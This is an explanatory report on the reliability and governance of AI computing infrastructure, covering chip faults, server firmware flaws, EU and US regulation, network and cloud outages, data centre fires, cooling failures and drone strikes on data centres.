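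Factory testing can't catch all of this. According to *LLM-PRISM*, heavy AI workloads can bring out defects in borderline chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress tests. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, points to circuits that the chip's error protection doesn't cover. Designers could protect more of them, but that would use space and power on every chip to guard against faults in very few.

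Meta could find its seven bad servers because it ran both the training and the servers. It built a tool that repeats exactly the same training on different servers and compares the results to find any server that gives a different answer. A developer that rents its chips can tell that training has gone wrong but may not know which physical machine caused the problem. The cloud provider can identify the machine, but it ordinarily can't see the training. If the provider tests the suspect chip for an hour and finds nothing, it may put the chip back into service for the next customer.

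Errors can be harder still to notice once a model is in use. During training, an engineer can watch for irregularities in a loss curve that should fall smoothly, but a hospital that receives the wrong priority for a brain scan has nothing to compare it with, and would be more likely to suspect the model than the chip.

### A server flaw from discovery to patch

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. American Megatrends (AMI) writes the firmware, or built-in software, for many of these controllers. In late 2024, researchers at the security company Eclypsium were checking AMI's repair of a 2023 flaw in this firmware when they found a similar one that let an attacker bypass the login.

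AMI issued a fix on 11 March 2025, but most server owners had to wait for their server's maker to build it into the firmware for each model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise released its update for the Cray XD670, a server used for AI, on 20 March, and Lenovo apparently took until 17 April, according to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported in March that both had already released fixes, which conflicts with those dates. Dell's servers were unaffected because Dell uses its own controller.

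After that, whoever ran the servers had to install the update. This meant taking machines out of service, which gave operators with clusters full of paying customers a reason to delay. The customers could not install the update themselves, and many probably never knew which company's firmware their rented servers used.

On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. It was the first flaw in a management controller to appear there, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until 16 July to act, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The deadline did not apply to private companies. CISA's list does not include victims, so it cannot be used to tell how many servers attackers had reached.

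Network World reported that researchers had found more than 1,000 of these controllers reachable from the internet, and an attacker already inside a company's network could reach others. An intruder could take over a server, install malicious software beneath the operating system, force endless restarts or permanently damage the hardware. Eclypsium, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells firmware security tools, had shown in 2019 that malicious firmware could stay on a rented server from one customer to the next. The new customer could therefore meet all its obligations under the shared responsibility model and still be using a compromised server.

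Repairs can also fail. Supermicro, another large server maker, had to issue a second fix after researchers bypassed the first, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. Operators sometimes find flaws themselves. CoreWeave's internal attack team discovered one in Supermicro's firmware that affected 23 motherboard models, and ZeroPath lists the updated versions. A large cloud provider can afford such a team, but a small one mostly has to wait for others to find the problem.

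### When the supplier and the customer both contribute

The AMI flaw began with one supplier, but responsibility is harder to assign for a flaw in Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a tool that reports the temperature, workload and errors of GPUs. The security company Lava scanned the internet between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could read the tool's data without a password. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and held over 12,000 GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), an outsider could crash the tool on some of these servers, which would hide the GPUs' condition from their operators and might slow the AI work on the same machine.

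Lava's researchers first assumed that the operators had set the tool up badly. They then got the same result with Nvidia's unmodified official version. Nvidia published a security bulletin on 28 July. But the customers had also left the tool open to the internet, and the cloud providers had not installed it. Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had deployed all the copies Lava found on its servers, and its security team contacted those customers.

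In this case, Nvidia could change the program, the customers could close the opening, and Voltage Park could pass on the warning. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's co-founder, blames the rush for capacity, telling Cybernews that providers are growing faster than they can secure their systems and that customers often don't know what they are inheriting. He sells security services, but the number of exposed servers supports his account.

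Customers also have many updates to keep up with. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software on 30 September 2026, and rated 63 of the 98 driver flaws as high severity. Installing every update as soon as it is released would mean repeated interruptions, so operators have to choose between them, which they can only do well if they know what they own. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, but they included specialists from security, finance and defence, who ought to know more than most.

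### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, few laws required chip or server makers to fix security flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to fix them in "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Parts sold separately count as products, so an accelerator, a management controller's firmware and a finished server can each have a manufacturer with its own duties if they are sold in the EU.

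The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security, but the final report is then due a month after the fuller notice. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These rules also cover products sold before the Act, so they apply to the H100s already in European data centres.

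Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and list each product's main software components. They must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Products must be checked for compliance before they carry the CE mark. Manufacturers can check most products themselves, but processors with security functions are on a list of "important" products, which manufacturers can assess themselves only if they follow approved standards.

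An importer must confirm that the manufacturer has done the assessment and supplied the documents, and must not sell a product that it believes does not meet the requirements. A distributor has lighter duties, mainly checking the CE mark and the paperwork. If either sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it, the law treats that company as the manufacturer. A reseller that sells Taiwanese servers under its own brand would therefore have to handle their flaws for years.

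The Act might have helped in the AMI case, but only partly. AMI and the server makers would all have had to report the attacks once they knew of them, and a server maker that finds a flaw in a bought-in component must tell the component's maker. But the Act requires fixes "without delay" and sets no deadline in days, so Lenovo's 37 days would not automatically have broken the law. The Act also does not require a data centre operator to install the update, and that duty, where it exists, comes from other laws.

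Several other things fall outside the Act:

- Renting out computing is a service, so the Act generally doesn't cover it. It covers remote processing only when the manufacturer provides it as a necessary part of a product.
- Chips that a company builds for its own data centres probably don't count, because nobody has put them on the market. Google's TPUs would be outside the Act in Google's own buildings and inside it when Google sells them to another operator.
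- Products made solely for national security or defence are exempt.
- Ordinary breakdowns and silent data corruption don't count unless an attacker could exploit them.
- Products sold before December 2027 need not meet the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Much of the hardware now in use will wear out without ever having to comply.

The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article on fines also takes effect in December 2027, so it is unclear what penalty a manufacturer could face for reporting late before then.

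In 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter objecting to early reporting. They argued that governments would build up a store of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or that agencies could use for surveillance. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report in some circumstances, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The specialists' concern was reasonable, but the AMI case shows that silence is also risky, because operators who don't know that attackers are already using a flaw have less reason to shut down their servers and patch them.

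### China's questions about the H20

The AMI and Nvidia monitoring flaws were mistakes. A government may also suspect that a manufacturer deliberately added a weakness, which is much harder to prove or rule out.

The H20 is a slower AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. Washington restricted its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain, with supporting documents, the alleged risk that the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to access or control it. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of either function in the H20.

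In a blog post in August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and wrote that they should not. He argued that any hacker who discovered a hidden off-switch could use it. That is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't prove that the chips don't have one.

It is hard to see what would prove that Nvidia's chips have no hidden functions. Nvidia has the design files and firmware source code, but the Chinese regulator has no reason to trust Nvidia's account of what they contain. TSMC makes the chips from the full layout, but the layout has tens of billions of transistors, and TSMC depends on Nvidia for a large share of its business. A buyer can monitor a chip for suspicious network traffic or take one apart under a microscope. Finding a hidden transmitter would settle the matter, but finding nothing would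 not rule out a function that was inactive during the test. Nvidia could also change the firmware later with an update.

Britain tried a more thorough approach with the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, overseen by British officials, to examine its source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had inspected matched the code running in British networks. The centre's engineers did find many ordinary security defects, which an attacker can use whether or not they are deliberate.

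In the H20 dispute, Nvidia wanted to sell chips and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones, so the security questions may have been partly a bargaining move. But Nvidia had to prove that its chips were secure, and it could not. Press reports in August described Chinese officials urging companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October, which it blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

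## Network failures, from server links to undersea cables

A working chip is useless if it can't reach other chips, its data or its users. It depends on the links inside its cluster, the links between data centres, and the public internet, including undersea cables. Different companies own and run these networks.

| Network | Who owns it | Who runs it | How it usually fails | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
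| Links inside a cluster | Usually the cloud provider that owns the servers | The provider's engineers, sometimes with the AI developer's | A dirty or worn-out optical part, a dead network card, a bug in a switch | Whoever runs the monitoring software, or the developer whose job stalls |
| Links between data centres | The cloud provider, or a network operator that leases it the fibre | Usually the cloud provider, with its own equipment at each end | A digger cuts the fibre, or an engineer enters a wrong setting | Engineers at either end, who see the signal vanish |
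| Public internet and undersea cables | Thousands of network operators; telecom groups and large cloud companies own the cables | Each operator runs its own part | Anchors, fishing gear, routing mistakes, wrong addresses | The operator of the broken part, though users often notice before anyone can explain the cause |

Links between data centres used to matter little for training because a whole job fitted on one site, but that is changing. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same job. A construction crew that accidentally cuts the cable could now slow the chips at both sites, unless Microsoft has a second route.

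### One faulty part in a job of 50,000 chips

Servers in a large cluster mostly exchange data over optical fibre. Each end of the fibre has a transceiver, a small plug-in part that turns electrical signals into light and back. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe a transceiver malfunction during an OpenAI training job on 50,000 GPUs. The transceiver's four links dropped in and out for about a minute. Only three of the servers on those links were part of the job, but the whole job ran about 25% slower because the other GPUs had to wait for the slowest ones.

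At the $7.80 per chip per hour used earlier, 50,000 chips cost $6,500 a minute, so the incident wasted about $1,600. The loss was small because the network spreads each transfer over many paths and drops any path that loses data. On an ordinary network, the job might have crashed. A ten-minute restart would have cost $65,000, plus the cost of repeating the work done since the last saved copy.

A developer that rents its chips by the hour would bear that cost. It would probably get no service credit, because contracts like CoreWeave's may not count slow or stalled chips as downtime. The transceiver's maker would usually owe only a replacement.

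Such faults are rare for any one link but common across a cluster. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each link lasts five years on average before failing. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail roughly every 26 minutes. According to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), link failures caused by optical parts and network cards were the most common kind of failure in one GPU cluster over ten months of 2025.

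The repair is often simple. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes technicians reseating, cleaning or swapping the transceiver, but engineers may first have to run tedious tests to find the faulty card. Some faults are also hard to notice. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), broken network cards made a training job hang rather than crash, and a timer eventually ended it. At 50,000 chips, that wait would cost $6,500 a minute while every server appeared to be running.

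Fast recovery matters a great deal, at least in theory. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), Nvidia simulated a cluster of 256,000 nodes and found that exchanges of data took 53% longer when the network needed 0.1 seconds to route around a failed link, and 260% longer when it needed 0.3 seconds. Nvidia assumed an unusually high rate of link failures and sells equipment that shortens the delay.

OpenAI's cluster could recover quickly partly because its software tests every link every millisecond. The operator therefore usually learns of a fault before anyone else and can tell exactly which link or switch caused it. During another job, on 75,000 GPUs, four switches had to restart, with hardly any effect on training. One had stayed on but stopped forwarding data, a kind of fault that a switch's own software can miss. But if the transceiver on a server's network card fails, all the card's links go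 down together, and Araujo and colleagues have no remedy for that yet. They also compared their method with the usual one only on small test clusters.

OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia developed the design and published the specification for anyone to use. In a contract dispute, a cloud provider that blames a network failure on events outside its control may therefore have to explain why it did not use a free method of surviving them.

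### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A network can also fail when every cable and server is working. On 19 and 20 October 2025, much of AWS's Northern Virginia region went down because of an error in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a service's name into the numerical address of a machine. The account below follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), and times are Pacific.

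DynamoDB is a database that many customers and other AWS services rely on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses for it. Another, the Enactor, puts the latest list into the directory. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres so that the work continues if one fails.

That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it could install that list, a second Enactor installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second Enactor, in its routine cleanup of old lists, deleted the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main regional address blank, and none of the Enactors could repair it.

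The address disappeared at 11:48 pm. Engineers had identified the cause by 12:38 am and restored the entry by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40 am. But AWS's system for launching rented servers used DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines, and had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When the database came back, the launch system tried to re-register all of these machines at once, but the attempts kept timing out and restarting. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system from 4:14 am.

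New servers then started without working network connections, because the system that sets up those connections had a backlog. Health checks marked these servers as broken and took equipment out of service, including some that worked, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, about 14 and a half hours after it began, but the company did not finish restoring some data-analysis clusters until 4:05 am the next day.

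The outage affected container services, the Lambda service for running small programs, and Amazon Connect, which runs call centres. Callers to those centres heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open a support case for almost three hours. The outage also took the messaging app Signal offline for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Customers could not have prevented the fault, and only some of the usual precautions helped.

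| Precaution | Did it help? |
|---|---|
| Having enough servers running beforehand | Yes, servers already running stayed healthy, though programs on them that needed DynamoDB failed |
| Keeping a copy of the database in another region | Largely; customers could use the copy, but updates to and from Virginia lagged |
| Spreading work across several data centres within Northern Virginia | Not against the database failure, because they all used the same regional address |
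| Planning to launch extra servers in Virginia when needed | No, launches failed or were unreliable for much of the day |
| Working only in other regions | Mostly, but some customers of the Redshift data service could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half |

An AI training job already running in Virginia could therefore have carried on, but if one of its servers had broken that morning, the developer might have waited hours for a replacement. A hospital that had paid for a second copy of its scan service in another region would probably have kept the service running. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived arguments among engineers about running services in several regions or leaving public clouds. Both options cost money. A customer in another region also had no practical way of knowing that one of its logins depended on Virginia.

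Afterwards, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also promised to limit how much equipment a failed health check could remove.

### A cut cable in the Gulf of Finland

On 25 December 2024 the oil tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the seabed between Finland and Estonia, damaging a power cable and four telecom cables. Internet users noticed little because operators rerouted the traffic.

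Ships often damage undersea cables, mostly by accident, and the cables' owners arrange the repairs. They usually have a standing contract with a company that keeps a repair ship ready. Staff on shore estimate where the break is by timing how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back. The repair ship then hooks the cable, lifts both ends and splices in a new piece. The cables' owners pay first and try to recover the money from whoever caused the damage. Prosecutors said the Eagle S repairs cost at least €60 million. Most of that was presumably for the power cable.

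Finnish authorities boarded the tanker after it entered their waters, and prosecutors charged the captain and two officers. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has full authority only within 12 nautical miles of its shore. The court treated the damage as a navigation accident, which left prosecution to the Cook Islands, whose flag the ship flew, or to the crew's home countries. The prosecutors appealed.

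The ruling gave the leading role to a state with little stake in the cables. Finland's argument for jurisdiction over harm felt in Finland is attractive, but if every affected state could prosecute, a captain might face trial in several countries for one accident. Neither approach helps a cloud customer whose service slows down, since the customer owns no part of the cable and has probably never dealt with its owner.

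### Licences for carriers and cables

Authority over networks is clearer on land. In the United States, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) explains that telecommunications carriers need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under section 214 of the Communications Act. A carrier is, broadly, a company that transports other people's communications for a fee. The FCC authorises domestic carriers automatically, but companies must apply to offer international service. It refused China Mobile's application in 2019 and revoked China Telecom's authorisation in 2021. Carriers must also report serious outages to the FCC.

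Anyone who lands an undersea cable in the United States needs a separate licence, even a cloud company that carries only its own traffic. Google and Meta planned to run the Pacific Light cable to Hong Kong, but US security agencies objected, and the FCC licensed only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. In August 2025 the FCC adopted rules under which it presumes it will refuse licences to companies controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China. The rules also restrict leasing cable capacity to such companies, ban equipment from listed suppliers and require cyber and physical security plans.

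### No data centre equipment rule yet

The Covered List is the FCC's list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. It began with named companies such as Huawei. When an executive branch security body decides that a product poses such a risk, the FCC has to add it. Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List* describes the effect as a ban on new models, since most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before sale in the United States. Models already authorised can generally stay on sale.

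The Commerce Department has a different power. It can review and block deals for technology or services from companies linked to a foreign adversary, under rules made final in December 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). It has used this power against the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky and against Chinese technology in connected cars. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2021), the interim version of the rules, listed data storage, cloud services and network management among the possible sources of danger, so it plainly covers data centres.

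Neither agency appears to have issued a rule specifically on foreign equipment in American data centres by early December 2026. Commerce had considered one, but the Trump administration shelved it before a meeting with China's president, as Alper, in *Democrats take aim at Trump for shelving China tech measures*, reported in February. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers and hoped to publish it within the year. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), from 10 November, lists drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots as the foreign-made categories so far, and no transceivers. (Commerce's rule of 16 November, which counts linked data centres together, controls who may rent American chips, not which foreign parts a data centre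 contains.)

More general rules already affect data centres. The inverter ban covers equipment that their power systems may need. Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused to authorise certain new products with logic chips from listed companies. Within weeks, it blocked two products because they had parts from Huawei's chip subsidiary. According to Legal 500, there is no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban, so manufacturers have to identify those companies on their own.

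The case for a transceiver ban is that someone could use a hostile part to steal data or disrupt a cluster. The main practical objection is that Chinese firms are among the largest makers of transceivers, which data centres often have to replace. A senior US Army official made a similar complaint about two proposals in Congress to limit Chinese equipment in defence data centres, saying that American industry does not yet make some of the components (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*, 2026). A ban would also be hard to enforce, because resellers, relabelled parts and subsidiaries routinely undermine such bans (Stan, *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres*, 2026).

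### When hosting and networking have different regulators

American law treats a company that carries data for the public as a carrier, but not one that only stores or processes data, although both may have equipment in the same room. After China Telecom lost its licence, it could still run US data centres and points of presence, the sites where networks connect. In April 2026 the FCC voted to propose rules to "close any regulatory gaps", as quoted in TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. The rules could stop China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from running US data centres, and part of the plan would forbid American carriers to connect with the three companies.

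The gap was avoidable under the law, because Commerce could have used its own power to act directly against the Chinese companies' hosting businesses. It had prepared a ban on China Telecom's US operations, but the administration shelved that along with the data centre measure. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, Jeydel asks what purpose Commerce's technology office still has now that the FCC does so much of this work.

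Cloud providers and carriers also differ in how they report outages. AWS is not a carrier for these purposes, so it had no duty to report to the FCC in October 2025. Elsewhere, laws such as the EU's NIS2 do require cloud providers to report serious outages. AWS has promised to publish a summary after any major outage and keep it available for at least five years. The FCC normally keeps carriers' reports confidential, so the public probably learnt more from AWS than it would have from a carrier. But AWS decided what to include and gave no estimate of its customers' losses, and a smaller cloud provider could publish nothing.

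Private links between data centres also fall largely outside these rules. A cloud company that uses its own fibre for its own traffic is not offering a service to the public, so it generally needs no carrier licence unless the cable lands from overseas. This gap matters less for the large developers that rent the chips, because they can negotiate for information and credits, but a hospital that loses its scan service when such a link breaks may never learn who owned the fibre.

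## Fire, cooling, electricity and attack at data centres

AWS engineers could fix the October 2025 fault by typing commands because no equipment had broken. After a fire or a cooling failure, somebody has to go into the building, and the data centre operator usually decides who. The operator controls the batteries, cooling plant and backup generators, and chooses the contractors who work on them. The electricity supplier's control ends at the site's grid connection. Tenants such as cloud providers and AI developers can't work on most of this equipment, but they can pay to keep a second copy of their service in another building.

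### The Pangyo fire of 2022

When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running until the generators start. Many operators now use lithium-ion batteries, which take up less space than the older lead-acid kind. But a damaged lithium-ion cell can overheat and set fire to the cells next to it, and the gas extinguishers common in data centres do little to cool the cells.

On 15 October 2022, batteries caught fire on the third basement floor of a data centre in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. SK C&C, part of the SK conglomerate, ran the site. Its best-known tenant was Kakao, whose messaging app KakaoTalk reaches about 90% of Koreans. KakaoTalk was down for about 10 hours, and Kakao took 127 hours and 33 minutes to restore all its services.

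Choi and Cha report the government's findings from that December in *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*. SK C&C's monitoring system had shown normal battery temperatures until just before the fire. The batteries were not fully separated from some of the backup power equipment, so the fire disabled that equipment too. SK C&C had a fire manual but no detailed plan or drills for a fire like this one. It had to cut the power so that firefighters could use water safely.

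Power returned at about 5 am on 19 October, but Kakao didn't finish its recovery until about 42 hours later. The government blamed this mainly on Kakao's failure to keep adequate copies of its operation and management tools in other data centres. The search company Naver, a tenant in the same building, had such copies and restored most of its main services within 20 minutes to 12 hours. Naver also had a large data centre of its own elsewhere, which makes the comparison a little unfair to Kakao. Still, SK C&C could have prevented the fire, and Kakao could have made the outage much shorter.

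The two companies began arguing within days. Kakao blamed a battery made by another SK company, while SK denied that its monitoring system had shown any trouble, according to DCD's *SK's Li-ion batteries blamed for data center fire behind Kakao outage*. SK C&C said it had asked for Kakao's understanding before cutting the power, but Kakao said SK C&C had simply notified it (The Korea Times, 2022). SK's chairman later told lawmakers that he felt "grave responsibility", according to DCD's *SK Group takes full responsibility for data center fire*.

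After an apology, it was still unclear who would pay. According to Lee's *Insurance Payouts of 7 Billion Won, 40 Billion Won in First Compensation*, SK C&C could expect about 7 billion won from its fire insurance, while Kakao needed more than 40 billion won for a first round of compensation. Kakao (2023) put the final cost of compensating its users and business partners at 27.5 billion won, about $20 million.

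Most users of free services received very little. The government had counted 105,116 damage reports, of which 13,198 described financial losses from free services. Kakao gave the general public three sets of KakaoTalk emoticons, two of which expired after 90 days. Small businesses could apply for money, and a business that had lost up to 300,000 won in sales received 30,000 won. Only 451 applied, and the 205 that qualified received about 50 million won in total, or roughly $180 each. Kakao had no contractual duty to pay them anything, so this was more than the law required, but it may have seemed inadequate to a taxi driver who lost a weekend's fares.

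A citizens' group and five individuals sued Kakao for 1 million won each. Asia Economy's *Citizen Group in 'Meoktong Incident' Lawsuit Against Kakao* reports their argument that consumers should not have to prove their losses. A court proposed a settlement in which Kakao would "express regret" and try to prevent a repeat. Kakao objected, and the court sent a revised version the next day, according to Asia Economy's *Court Delivers Revised Mediation Decision to Kakao*.

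Companies with large losses can do better in court, though slowly. Samsung SDS, an IT company, sued several firms in 2017 over a 2014 fire at its Gwacheon data centre. Asia Economy's *Supreme Court Orders Samsung SDS to Pay 28.3 Billion KRW* reports that it sought 68.36 billion won and that the Supreme Court eventually upheld an award of about 28.38 billion won against five companies, including the one then managing the building.

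South Korea's parliament acted faster than the courts, amending three laws in December 2022 to make large online services plan for disasters and keep backup systems (Korea JoongAng Daily, *National Assembly passes bill requiring data backup plan of IT service providers*, 2022). The duties took effect in July 2023 and also cover data centre operators. Kim's *Korea Unveils 15 Companies Subject to Disaster Management Obligations* reports that the government named 15 companies, seven of them platforms such as Kakao, Google and AWS. Since 2025, large services have also had to tell users, including non-paying ones, about interruptions of two hours or more (MLex, *South Korea tightens tech-service outage rules following Kakao incident*, 2025).

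### The Daejeon fire of 2025

The South Korean government made private companies separate batteries from servers after the Pangyo fire, but was slower to do the same in its own buildings. The National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which houses the government's computers, decided to move the batteries at its Daejeon centre from the server rooms to the basement. On 26 September 2025, workers were moving them when a battery sparked and set fire to a server room on the fifth floor.

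All 709 government systems at the centre stopped. Firefighters took almost 22 hours to put the fire out completely. NIRS restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November and moved the other 16 to its Daegu centre by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. These figures come from 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a review by South Korea's national AI strategy committee. Civil servants also permanently lost files from a shared drive that had no outside backup.

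The state auditor published its findings on 7 September 2026. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), NIRS had signed a 3.04 billion won contract with a joint venture of two companies. One passed its entire share to a third company for 1.03 billion won, and the other handed its share to its partner for 910 million won. The third company then gave much of the physical work to two firms not registered to do electrical work. Their workers dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The auditor concluded that sparks between two racks had probably started the fire.

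Subcontracting like this was illegal, but NIRS had several chances to spot it. One of the two contractors missed all ten progress meetings. The other told NIRS that outside workers were coming, but NIRS did not check who employed them or whether they were registered. Five months before the fire, an official refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). After the fire started, the centre asked firefighters to avoid using water on the equipment.

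The workers who made the mistake had no contract with NIRS, which didn't know which firms employed them. Within a week, police were investigating four people for negligence: a NIRS employee, the contractor's site manager, a worker and a representative of the firm supervising the job (BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*). The list is reasonable, but it leaves out whoever decided to pass the job down two levels of subcontractors.

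The NIRS batteries were 11 years old, past their recommended life of 7 to 10 years. An inspection in 2024 advised replacing them, but the 2025 inspection found no problem. Asia Economy's *Financial Services Restored* reports that LG Energy Solution made the batteries, another company made the backup power equipment, and NIRS ran and inspected them. Experts told the newspaper that it was unclear who was responsible for inspection and replacement. At Pangyo, companies in one group had built the site, made the batteries and run the building, but a fire still broke out.

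Recovery took three months because NIRS had no complete second copy of any system running elsewhere. An official from one of the tenant ministries told the committee that the ministry had asked for a backup system in March 2024 and that NIRS had refused until it settled its policy. The official also said that claiming damages from NIRS was difficult even when NIRS caused the failure. The ministries ran the software and NIRS ran the machines, but nobody was in charge of the whole. NIRS had not set recovery times, and 12 of the 58 most important systems were down for more than three weeks.

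NIRS put the damage at 59.7 billion won, or $44 million. A study commissioned by the auditor included the costs to society and put the total at 351.1 billion won. The private-sector rules had not applied to public centres, and in June 2025 nearly 70% of the sites running the government's most important systems still kept batteries and servers together. Stricter battery rules for public sites took effect in February 2026, and the government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

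### Ten hours without futures trading

A densely packed server hall can overheat within minutes of its chillers stopping, because servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The operator runs the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, often with contractors. The tenant can see the temperature rise and shut down its machines, but it can't restart the chillers.

CME Group runs some of the world's largest futures markets from a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CME sold the building to the operator CyrusOne in 2016 and leased back space in it for 15 years. The cooling failed late on 27 November 2025, and trading stopped for more than ten hours. CyrusOne said that its staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the system (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*,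 2025).

Data centre operators often promise 99.999% availability (Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage*, 2025), which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. CyrusOne's overnight outage lasted longer than that standard allows in a century. The company has since added backup cooling (Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*).

According to *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*, a Particle.news summary of press reports, CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it because early information suggested that the outage would be short. If that is right, CME based an expensive decision on someone else's estimate of how long the repair would take. Switching sites is also risky, because every trading firm has to reconnect. A tenant can rely less on such estimates by deciding in advance how long it will wait before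 switching, whatever the operator says about the repair.

Operators typically compensate the client after this kind of failure, according to industry sources quoted by Carrier Management (2025). Neither CyrusOne nor CME has published the amount. If the lease follows the usual pattern, CME would get some of its rent back, but traders who couldn't sell on Friday morning would get nothing from CyrusOne.

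### When the grid goes down

The electricity supplier has to maintain its lines and substations, but its contract terms usually protect it from claims for ordinary interruptions. Operators therefore plan to run without the grid for a day or more, using batteries, diesel generators and contracted fuel deliveries.

Backup power at data centres often works. In March 2025 a substation fire in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day, while nearby data centres kept running on their own generators. The official investigation found that the transmission company, National Grid, had recorded a warning sign of moisture in the transformer in 2018 and had not acted on it. National Grid was therefore at fault for the power cut, but the airport closed and the data centres did not because of what each had installed on its own side of the connection.

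Generators won't help if the fire service orders the operator to turn them off, as happened during the first confirmed military strikes on a major cloud company's data centres.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

The data centre operator is responsible for protecting against ordinary physical attacks. It puts up the fences, hires the guards and decides who gets a pass. Law enforcement also helps. In 2021, a Texas man who planned to blow up an AWS data centre in Virginia tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI agent, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

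Fences do not protect data centres from drones. On 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes, objects hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department cut off both the grid supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power, according to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the Emirates and that another drone had landed close enough to damage a third site in Bahrain (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that some sites had water damage from firefighting as well as structural damage.

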